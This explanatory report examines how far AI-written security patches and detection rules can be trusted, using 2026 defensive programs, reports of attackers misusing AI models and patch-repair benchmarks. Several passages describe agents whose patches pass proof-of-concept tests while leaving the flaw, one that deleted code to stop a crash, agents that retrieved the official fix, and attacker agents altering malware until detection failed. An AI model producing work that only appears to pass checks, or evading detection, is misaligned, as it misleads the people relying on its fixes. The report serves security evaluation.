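# Trusting AI-written defenses when AI also writes the attacks

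## What are AI-written defenses, and why does it matter that attackers use the same models?

AI-written defenses are computer security measures written wholly or partly by an AI model, such as software patches, rules that detect attacks and policies that limit access. Security staff used to write these by hand. In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a program to use their strongest models for defense. Meanwhile, state espionage groups and criminals use models from some of the same developers to find flaws and break into systems. A company that installs an AI-written fix may therefore depend on one model while an attacker uses a closely related model to look for weaknesses the fix left.

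### Patches, detection rules and security policies

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program, or in the way somebody set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. A patch is a change to the program's code meant to remove a vulnerability. Suppose a photo-album program fetches picture number n without checking that the album holds that many pictures. A request for picture 5,000 in an album of 40 makes the program read some unrelated part of the computer's memory, or crash. The patch can be a single line, which a plus sign marks here:

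```
  photo get_photo(album a, int n) {
+     if (n >= a.count) return NO_PHOTO;
      return a.photos[n];
  }
```

The new line stops the request for picture 5,000, but a request for picture -1 still gets through because -1 is smaller than 40, and the program reads memory outside the album. A slightly different mistake, `n >= a.count - 1`, would make the program refuse legitimate requests for the last picture in every album. The patch can also cause a new crash if another part of the program cannot handle the answer `NO_PHOTO`.

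A detection rule leaves the program alone and watches what happens around it. It is a written pattern that raises an alert when logs, files, email or network traffic match it. A simple one looks for password guessing:

```
event:   failed login
count:   more than 10 in 5 minutes, same account
action:  alert the security team
```

The rule misses an attacker who guesses passwords slowly enough to stay under the threshold. It also goes off when an employee's phone keeps trying last month's password. That is a false positive, an alert or finding raised on something harmless. If the team also lets the rule lock accounts, anyone who knows a colleague's user name can use the rule to shut that colleague out.

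A security policy is a machine-enforced statement of who or what may do which action on which resource. The system refuses whatever no policy allows:

```
allow   group: payroll   action: read   resource: /payroll/*
```

This policy keeps most staff out of the payroll folder. It doesn't protect the copy that a nightly backup leaves in a folder that all staff can open. It also locks out the auditor, because nobody thought to add them to the payroll group. If the writer had used `*` (any action) instead of `read`, every payroll clerk could also delete the records.

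The locked-out auditor complains the same morning, but the exposed backup may go unnoticed for years because nothing visibly breaks.

### Checking a defense

The request for picture 5,000 is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that shows a vulnerability can be triggered. Developers use it to confirm that a reported flaw is real and run it again after patching. They usually also run regression tests, existing tests that check whether a change has broken what already worked. Here a regression test might fetch pictures 0 to 39 and compare them with the originals.

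An oracle is the test or procedure that decides whether a patch, rule or policy counts as correct. If the oracle for the photo album consists of the PoC and the regression test, the one-line patch passes because picture 5,000 no longer causes trouble and all 40 real pictures still appear. But the flaw remains for negative numbers, which neither test tries. An oracle for a detection rule could be a set of logs in which people have marked the attacks, and an oracle for a policy could be a list of requests with the right answer to each. These too can only catch mistakes in the cases somebody thought to include.

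The oracle matters more when the patch is written by an agent, which is an AI model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit code and run tests. An agent can try a patch, see a test fail, and try again until every test passes. This is much of why agents are useful, but it also means that a patch can pass every test the agent could run without fixing the flaw.

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or lineage. Examples are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models.

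### AI on the defending side

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, because of what it had seen in a new, unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and less careful people would soon have access to these abilities. To let defenders use the model first, Anthropic gave access to large technology companies, the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws before Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader program that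 offers security professionals three levels of access.

OpenAI launched Daybreak on May 11, 2026, to shorten the time between spotting a vulnerability and fixing it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Daybreak to Counter Anthropic's Mythos*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a continuous loop in which agents list the systems a company runs, search them for flaws, reproduce each flaw to confirm it, route it to the responsible team, patch it and verify the result. OpenAI wants people to review consequential changes and "independently verify deployed fixes." In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that run essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

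Fixing vulnerabilities has become harder than finding them. Trail of Bits, a security firm that pairs its engineers with open-source maintainers under Daybreak, concluded after the first week that the advantage no longer lay in finding bugs. In *Introducing Patch the Planet*, the firm wrote that the difficulty lies in the work that follows, such as confirming a finding, judging its severity and writing a patch that a maintainer will accept. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Quincy Castro, the security chief of the software firm Chainguard, told Poireault of banks whose models had found vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix." In July, the US government responded to the growing number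 of reports with Gold Eagle, a program to receive and patch vulnerabilities in a coordinated way. Because there are more valid reports than people to handle them, there is strong pressure to let models write the patches too.

### AI on the attacking side

The best evidence about attackers comes from the companies whose models they use and from firms that investigate break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, detected in mid-September 2025, that was using AI against roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. This was not an isolated case, and Anthropic later analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

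Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, including Ukrainian and other European government bodies. Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts another of these cases, in which an operation involving Chinese undergraduates found more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the software's developer has a fix, in one month.

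The Russian-linked group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, alter the malware until it went undetected. Each new detection rule used to give defenders time, because the attacker had to rebuild tools by hand. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory," get around detections faster than defenders can write and deploy them.

Google's security researchers have seen similar developments with other models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they identified, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that they believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google worked with the software's vendor to disrupt the plan. The researchers did not think the criminals had used Gemini. They inferred the use of AI from the exploit code,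 which was tidy like a textbook example and included an invented severity score. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which does not make a program crash, so an oracle that only checks for crashes would have missed it. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from simple prompting to autonomous teams of agents. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, had already said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity," as quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

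None of this shows how much of all hacking depends on AI. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. It gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent over 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, its head, Kutscher (2026), attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. Attackers also do not seem to exploit AI-discovered flaws unusually often. They had exploited about 1% of them by July 2026, according to Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

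It is nonetheless well documented that attackers and defenders use models from the same families. Attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, while Glasswing's partners worked with Claude Mythos Preview. Google's vulnerability-repair tool, CodeMender, uses Gemini, and Google researchers have analyzed Android malware that also queries a Gemini model. So far defenders have had the stronger versions. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models.

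### How long defenders have

There are several measures of the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, and they start and end at different events. Google's researchers calculate a mean time to exploit, counted from the release of a patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives this mean as 63 days in 2018, -1 day in 2024 and an estimated -7 days in 2025.

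A negative average means that attacks began, on average, before the patch came out. Take four flaws that attackers first exploited 40 days before the patch, 2 days before it, 4 days after it and 10 days after. The mean is (-40 - 2 + 4 + 10) / 4, or -7 days, although half of the attacks came after the patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that was maliciously exploited before a patch was public. A few zero-days exploited long in advance can pull the average below zero, so the average does not mean that every flaw is under attack a week before its fix. The 2026 models cannot explain the fall in the average, because most of it had happened by 2024.

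Rapid7, another security firm, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalog of flaws known to be under attack. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026). Attacks begin before a flaw is listed, sometimes long before, so the real interval is shorter. Rapid7 also found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

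AI may shorten the interval further. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays the account of an open-source maintainer who had heard only roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about. The maintainer's agents found the flaw before the public patch was available. This is one person's experience, but it undermines the usual practice of keeping a flaw quiet while a few people prepare the fix.

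Short intervals make machine-written defenses attractive but leave less time to check them. When attacks begin before a patch exists, even a perfect patch comes too late for the first victims, and a detection rule or a tighter policy may be the only protection until the patch arrives.

A defender needs to know whether an AI-written patch, rule or policy works, meaning that it stops the attack, leaves legitimate use alone and adds no new flaw. AI models increasingly do the testing and reviewing too, so the defender also needs to know whether those checks miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the defense. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May 2026 that different researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same vulnerabilities to the kernel's security list. That overlap is some reason to suspect that models also miss the same flaws.

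## How often does an AI-written patch really remove the vulnerability?

The measured success rate depends heavily on how the patches are tested. In a strict test from September 2026, the best AI agent's patches stopped the original proof-of-concept exploit in 97% of tasks. Only 59% of those same patches passed the full set of checks, which tried more inputs and tested whether the program still worked correctly.

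### What each check can catch

Researchers combine several checks. The photo-album program, with its 40 pictures and its PoC that asks for picture 5,000, shows what each one adds.

The simplest check is to build the program with the patch applied. This catches errors such as a misspelled variable name, but a patch that changes nothing important will still build.

The tester then replays the PoC by requesting picture 5,000 again. A program can read the wrong memory without crashing, so testers usually build it with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and prints a report when it misuses memory. Replay exposes a patch that misses the flaw entirely, but a patch that blocks only the number 5,000 still passes.

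Regression tests check whether a patch has broken something that used to work, such as opening the last picture in the album. But developers usually write these tests before anyone knows about the flaw. According to *DeepDiff* (2026), a proposal for better patch checking, the tests may never run the code that the patch changed.

The tester can also search for other inputs that trigger the same flaw by using a fuzzer, a program that generates many random or slightly altered inputs. Starting from the request for picture 5,000, a fuzzer might soon try 41 and -1, both of which trigger the flaw in the unpatched program. The one-line patch blocks 41 but not -1, so it fails this check. But a fuzzer can only find flaws in the code it reaches in the time it has. If a slideshow feature reads the album's memory directly and the fuzzer never starts a slideshow, it won't find the flaw there. *Root-Cause-Driven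 Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of checks that replay inputs, because a patch can pass all of them while another path still leads to the flaw.

A patch can also stop every attack by breaking part of the program. Suppose it makes the program load no more than 100 pictures from any album. The regression tests pass because their album has only 40. A tester can catch the mistake by giving the same harmless inputs to this program and a correctly patched one, then comparing the results. An album of 200 pictures would reveal the difference. Benchmark designers have a correct patch to compare with, but a security team facing a new flaw does not. The team can compare with the unpatched program instead, but then even the changes a correct patch is meant to make look like mistakes.

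Developer's tests, which a project's developers add with their own fix, check for the behavior they intended, so a patch can fail them and still remove the flaw. For example, the album's developers might have decided that a request for a missing picture should bring up a gray placeholder, and written a test for that. A patch that brings up an error page instead would fail the test even though it closes the hole. These tests also arrive with the human fix, too late for a team that needs a patch now.

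An expert can also read the patch and judge whether it fixes the cause of the vulnerability. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* says such reviews are usually reliable but take too much work to keep up with today's backlogs.

### Memorized fixes and surface fixes

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) began with SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 tasks that accepts any patch that stops the proof-of-concept exploit. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had two reasons to doubt that score.

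One was memorization. The flaws in SEC-bench are public and so are their fixes, which means that a model may have seen the right answer in training. To look for copies, the researchers scored how closely each AI-written patch resembled the developers' own:

```
similarity = 0.3 × T + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D
```

T measures how many short runs of code the two patches share. K does the same but gives extra weight to programming keywords such as `if` and `return`. S and D compare the structure of the surrounding code and the way data moves through it. All four run from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a patch as memorized if the combined score exceeded 0.75. For example, a patch with 0.8 for T and K and 0.7 for S and D would score 0.76 and count as memorized. On 100 patches that three people had also compared by eye, the score produced no false positives and missed very few real matches.

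On SEC-bench, 22.0% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the threshold. The figure was 27.7% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, and 24.3% for the open-source agent OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average was 25%, compared with 11% when the same three models had only the vulnerable code and no tools.

Shen and colleagues suspect that agents see more of the surrounding code and that this helps the model recall the old fix. Alternatively, an agent that can run the program may work out the correct fix on its own more often, and correct fixes tend to look alike because most are short. In the 920 real vulnerabilities that Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) collected for *CyberGym-E2E*, the median developer fix changed seven lines. The 25% therefore suggests that memorization may be raising scores, but some of those patches may not be copies. Shen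 and colleagues say that they cannot trace any patch to training data.

The other doubt was about where the agents made their changes. When a program crashes, the sanitizer prints a stack trace, a list of the functions running at that moment. In SEC-bench, 81% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on that list. For 92 tasks, the developers had made their fix outside the listed functions, yet 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks changed a listed function and still passed.

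One such flaw was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes packed a function's inputs incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another component tried to unpack them. The developers corrected the packing, while the agent added a check where the crash had happened. With the agent's patch, other routines that unpacked inputs could still read the wrong memory, and some calls that did not crash still computed with the wrong values.

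### How PatchBench works

To make both shortcuts harder, Shen and colleagues took historical flaws in C and C++ programs and kept only those where the developers' fix lay outside the stack trace. They reintroduced each flaw by reversing its fix in the newest version of the project where the flaw would still work. They then renamed variables and rearranged loops and conditions around the flaw so that the old fix no longer fit.

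The researchers also read every official fix, because some do not address the cause of the vulnerability. One fix to the graphics library Skia only changed the format of the fuzzer's inputs, so the old PoC no longer worked. The researchers discarded tasks with fixes like this and removed unrelated changes from the other fixes. This left 213 tasks from 32 projects, each with a hand-checked reference patch. The agents' patches for PatchBench rarely resembled the reference patches, with between 0% and 1.4% exceeding the similarity threshold.

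The researchers tested 11 agents. Each received the project's code, the PoC, the sanitizer's report and the commands to build and run the program, but had no web access. Most had a budget of $5 per task.

To check the patches, the researchers ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each on every vulnerable program. One followed the PoC's path through the program and branched off from it, finding a median of 33 further crashing inputs per flaw. The other searched more broadly and found a median of 4. A patch passes the researchers' security validation if neither the original PoC nor any of the other crashing inputs still causes a sanitizer error.

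A patch must also pass semantic validation, which requires that harmless inputs cause no new sanitizer errors, that the program's output match that of the version with the reference patch, and that the program pass every project test that the reference version passes. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both kinds of validation.

### From 97% to 59%

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks. Its results narrow as the checks accumulate:

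| Checks passed | Tasks out of 213 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original PoC | 207 | 97.2% |
| All known crashing inputs | 174 | 81.7% |
| All known crashing inputs and semantic validation | 126 | 59.2% |

Thirty-three patches stopped the proof of concept but not all of its variants. Another 48 stopped every known crashing input but changed the program's normal behavior or failed the project's tests.

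Some of those 48 patches may have removed the flaw but broken something else. The researchers examined the 18 that failed only the output comparison and concluded that none had fixed the vulnerability. They also reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of Codex's, or about 9 of the 126, still left the cause partly unfixed. Codex therefore appears to have removed the vulnerability in 117 to 147 tasks (55% to 69%), depending on how many of the 30 patches that failed other parts of semantic validation also removed it.

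The 11 agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks on average but solved only 45.3%, so PoC replay overstates success by a factor of 1.83. PoC replay also ranks the agents badly. OpenHands with the older GPT-5 stopped the PoC in 96.2% of tasks, compared with 77.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it solved slightly fewer tasks, 42.3% compared with 44.1%.

When the researchers raised the budget from $5 to $25 per task, the share of tasks Codex solved rose only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

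Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed validation, 41 had the same weakness as the mruby patch, a narrow check added near the crash site. Other agents made cruder mistakes. Buttercup, a specialized repair system built by Trail of Bits, stopped an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI by deleting the block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Claude Code rewrote a loop in assimp, a library for loading 3D models, which removed the overflow but gave the loaded models the wrong number of faces.

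In PatchBench, the stack trace never lists the function that needs fixing, so agents would probably do better on a random sample of C and C++ flaws. But sanitizers detect only certain mistakes, mainly misuse of memory, so PatchBench doesn't measure how well the same agents repair a missing permission check, which gives the wrong person access without causing a crash.

### What the developers wanted

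*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) evaluates patches with developers' tests instead of comparing them with a reference patch. The tests come from the official fixes for 112 historical bugs in 84 C/C++, Go and Rust projects.

One of their examples is `range()`, a function in the web programming language PHP that makes a list running from one value to another. PHP gives every type of value a code number, and `range()` checked whether both values were text by adding their code numbers. The codes for a number and a list could add up to the same total as the codes for two pieces of text, so PHP treated the list as text and crashed. The PoC is `range(9.9, [])`, where `[]` is an empty list.

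PHP's developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. Another plausible patch leaves the addition alone and reports an error if either value turns out not to be text. The two patches behave differently:

| Call | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|
| `range(9.9, [])`, the PoC | no crash | no crash |
| `range(9.9, '0')`, a legitimate call | makes a list of numbers | reports an error |

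PHP deliberately lets programmers mix a number with text that contains a number, as in the second call. Both patches pass PHP's older tests, which do not cover this case, but the defensive patch fails the developer's test, which does.

Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all," because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. That judgment seems too harsh for the defensive patch in this example. The patch stops PHP from misusing memory, and the owner of a website under attack might accept losing a rare use of `range()` for a few days. The criticism fits patches like the one for mruby much better.

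The researchers ran three Claude models of increasing strength in the same open-source agent, OpenCode:

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed regression tests | Passed developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The models differ little on the regression tests. Opus 4.7 stopped the PoC in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developer's tests. A team that checked patches only by replaying the PoC would have accepted all 101.

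Le and colleagues write that results on developer's tests improved "much more slowly" than results on the PoC, but their data only partly support this. The pass rate rose more on developer's tests, by 16.9 percentage points compared with 12.5 on the PoC. The claim does hold for the proportional drop in failures. PoC failures fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while developer's-test failures fell by less than a third, from 63 to 44. Most of the improvement on developer's tests came with Opus 4.7, the latest of the three models.

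Scores also depend on what an agent is told. With instructions for building and testing each project, Sonnet 4.0 stopped the PoC for 92% of C and C++ bugs, up from 72% without them. Its pass rate on the developer's tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or from 7 bugs to 9. In Go, showing the model a readable PoC raised its PoC pass rate from 69.4% to 95.2% and its pass rate on the developer's tests from 41.9% to 48.4%.

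Agents can also find the answer without having memorized it. In one trial with web search on, Claude Code downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. In another, the researchers left the agent the project's full history, and it found an earlier fix for a related bug and followed it almost line by line. Neither agent had to break a rule. A human developer would look in the same places, but the resulting score is weak evidence that an agent can fix flaws nobody has fixed yet.

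### What people found when they read the patches

In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, had people judge AI-written patches for 63 crashes from the final round of the AI Cyber Challenge. The group had competed in this contest for automated security systems, which was organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Experts had planted the flaws in 24 open-source projects written in C and Java, so when the contest took place, there were no earlier fixes that a model could have been trained on.

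In February 2026, the group tested ten combinations of agent and model, using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each combination had up to three attempts per crash and received the error messages when a patch failed to build, failed the project's tests or did not stop the PoC. The group reviewed all 630 final patches by hand, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

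The reviewers found 145 semantically incorrect patches, meaning patches that pass the automated checks but leave the flaw in place or wrongly change the program's behavior. They sorted the mistakes as follows, sometimes counting one patch under two headings:

| Mistake | Count |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behavior | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
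| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong way to defend against this kind of flaw | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

In the largest group, the patch fixed the bug but had side effects. Several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but then made the function stop early, which skipped the rest of its work. Patches in the next three groups mostly left the code open to attack. Some agents enlarged a block of memory so that it no longer overflowed, but didn't correct the miscalculation that caused the overflow. In a task based on the network analyzer Wireshark, many agents still relied on a length read from the network packet, even though an attacker can set that length to anything.

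One task was based on a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, that let outsiders trigger a risky lookup feature. The correct fix is to disable the feature entirely, but many agents instead restricted it to a list of approved protocols. Replaying the original proof-of-concept exploit would not reveal this mistake.

Team Atlanta could also measure progress against a 2025 study that tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 63 crashes. That agent fixed 33 of them (52%) correctly, and about 62% of its patches that passed the automated checks were correct. In 2026, the best combinations fixed about 45 (71%), and about 80% of their passing patches were correct. The weakest combination fixed about 36, slightly more than the 2025 agent, but its passing patches were no more trustworthy, since only about 60% were correct.

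The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. The clearest jump was from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Each combination ran only once, so differences of a few patches may be chance. Having another model choose among several agents' patches helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

### Low scores from simpler setups

Some widely quoted figures are much lower. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) found that only 24.8% of 319 patches for Java vulnerabilities were fully correct. Al-Maamari calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash in the description of the experiment, but both are fast, inexpensive models. The model worked without tools from one prompt containing the vulnerable code and the type of flaw, so it could not run the program or see whether its patch had failed.

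Of the patches, 51.4% failed both the exploit test and the project's test suite. This figure overstates how badly they broke the programs, because a single failed test counted as breaking the program. The median patch passed 99.9% as many of the project's tests as the human fix did. The 10.3% of patches that passed the project's tests but left the flaw exploitable are more worrying, because a team that ran only those tests would have installed them. The model fixed 45% of infinite loops but none of the input validation flaws, where a patch has to reflect what counts as valid input in that particular program.

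The experiment included no second attempts, so it cannot show whether refining a failed patch would help. Al-Maamari concludes that it is unlikely to, because almost none of the patches came close to a perfect score. But a failed patch could almost never come close, because half of the score depends on the exploit test, which a patch either passes or fails. A patch that is one character away from correct can score about the same as one that does nothing.

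Studies from 2025 found even lower rates. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 23 vulnerabilities in Python programs, giving them the source files for each. The best model fixed 5, as judged by rerunning the proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit, which is the check that agents now pass most easily. The most common error was looking for the flaw in the wrong place.

Meta published a benchmark called AutoPatchBench in April 2025 and tested several models on 113 flaws, each caused by a single function. About 60% of the patches built successfully and stopped the original crash. Only 5% to 11% also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate, for example, fell from 61.1% to 5.3% with these added checks.

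Meta's security experts then read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing, and accepted 5. The automated comparison, the strictest check in the study short of expert review, had passed 12 of the 44, including all 5 that the experts accepted. It was wrong about the other 7, but it correctly rejected 32 patches, which reduces the work left for experts.

### Newer models

PatchBench offers a further look at progress because it includes an older or weaker model and a newer or stronger one from three developers, all running in OpenHands:

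| Model in OpenHands | Stopped the PoC | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |

The two GPT models perform almost equally when their patches are tested against the proof of concept (PoC), but the newer model's solve rate is 16 percentage points higher. So the models have become better at removing the vulnerability, not just at stopping the crash they are shown. Testing only by replaying the PoC would have hidden most of that improvement.

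The newest models in the published PatchBench results are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. For newer models, the best evidence comes from *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026). Its 250 tasks use new vulnerabilities planted in real projects in eight programming languages. An agent receives the code and a description of what the system has to withstand, but no proof-of-concept exploit, so it must find the flaw before fixing it. Each task has its own exploits and tests, and the patch must block the exploits without breaking the program. The checks also reject the developers' published fix for the project's earlier vulnerability, so an agent cannot pass by reproducing that fix from memory.

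Each agent tried every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon with 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 64.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% and cost about four cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks in at least one of its four attempts. A security team could not fully benefit from the repeated attempts, because it would not have the benchmark's hidden checks to identify which patches worked.

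CWE-bench covers flaws that do not crash a program, and some of these are the hardest. The best agent on authentication and login sessions succeeded in 59.8% of attempts, and the best on cryptography and secret keys succeeded in 79.5%.

The eight-point gap between 67.1% in CWE-bench and 59.2% in PatchBench does not measure improvement in the models, because the two benchmarks set different tasks and checks. Agents in CWE-bench had the harder job because they had to find the flaw themselves, but PatchBench selected flaws whose cause lies away from the crash and compared the program's output with that of a reference version on many generated inputs. The fairest evidence of progress comes from studies that kept the tasks and checks the same. Two such studies, by Team Atlanta and by Le and colleagues, found gains of 17 to 19 percentage points in correct patches. Neither shows how quickly the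 remaining errors will disappear.

People write faulty patches too. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate in *SoK*, a survey of automated repair, that about 12% of security patches in general are defective. In that estimate, 7% do not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduce a new one. Even with the best agents, about 20% of the patches that passed Team Atlanta's automated checks were wrong. The comparison is rough because the two studies judged different patches by different standards.

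The benchmarks also use planted flaws or old ones that developers have already fixed. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a low success rate on six recent, complex vulnerabilities.

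## How do AI-written patches fare on new, complex vulnerabilities and in real projects?

The password-manager company 1Password tested two AI models on six serious vulnerabilities from spring 2026, and only 26.0% of attempts produced clean patches. Critics dispute that figure, and 1Password did not measure how well skilled people would do on the same vulnerabilities. Results from real projects show that AI finds flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them, but they do not show how many AI-written fixes work.

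### Six recent vulnerabilities

In 1Password's study, FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects"), Mierczuk and colleagues used six real flaws that became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, too recently for the models to have seen the fixes in training. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming library Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Their severity scores averaged 9.1 out of 10. Keith Hoodlet, one of the three researchers, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted flaws urgent enough that a defender would turn to an AI model.

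The researchers also required each official fix to change several files, functions or paths through the code. That makes the six harder than most, since the median fix in CyberGym-E2E changed only seven lines.

The team tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The agents worked in three modes: they wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of an automatic check, or explored freely. For each flaw there were nine prompts, which imitated different developers and differed in how complete and correct they were. The researchers repeated every combination 20 times:

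```
3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 repeats × 6 vulnerabilities × 2 models = 6,480 patches
```

They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
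| Fixed it but wrongly changed the program's behavior | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the patches in the last group left the flaw open. The Japanese technology writer 山下 (2026) reports in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* that 51.5% of all patches did this and 4.5% added a new vulnerability, while some did both. The models tended to close the path that the test exploit took but miss a neighboring path with the same flaw. They also missed related code in other files. Patches in the middle group closed the hole, but some also rejected valid input.

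More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile: they blocked the path to dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, both models often neutralized certain characters in the user's input before it reached an unsafe component. A correct fix replaces the component with a restricted version. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that 17% of all patches were robust fixes. That is about two-thirds of 26.0%, so it apparently excludes fixes that changed the program's behavior.

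An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automated validation. At a 26.0% success rate, a team would spend about $9.50 on attempts for each clean fix and would still have to work out which patch was clean.

The 26.0% success rate is less precise than the large number of patches suggests, because the patches all address the same six flaws and success varied widely between flaws. Changing the results on one flaw from all failures to all successes would raise the average by about 17 percentage points. The study is good evidence that failures on complex flaws are common, but it can't be used to predict the success rate on the next one.

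### Correct and incorrect advice

A person asking for a patch often includes a diagnosis or suggests a fix, and either may be wrong. The prompts in FLAWED reproduced this, with a large effect on the share of clean fixes:

| Information in the prompt | Clean fixes |
|---|---|
| Correct information and correct advice on the fix | 31% |
| No advice on the fix | 24.7% |
| Wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix | 15% |
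| A plausible but wrong fix | 7.4% |

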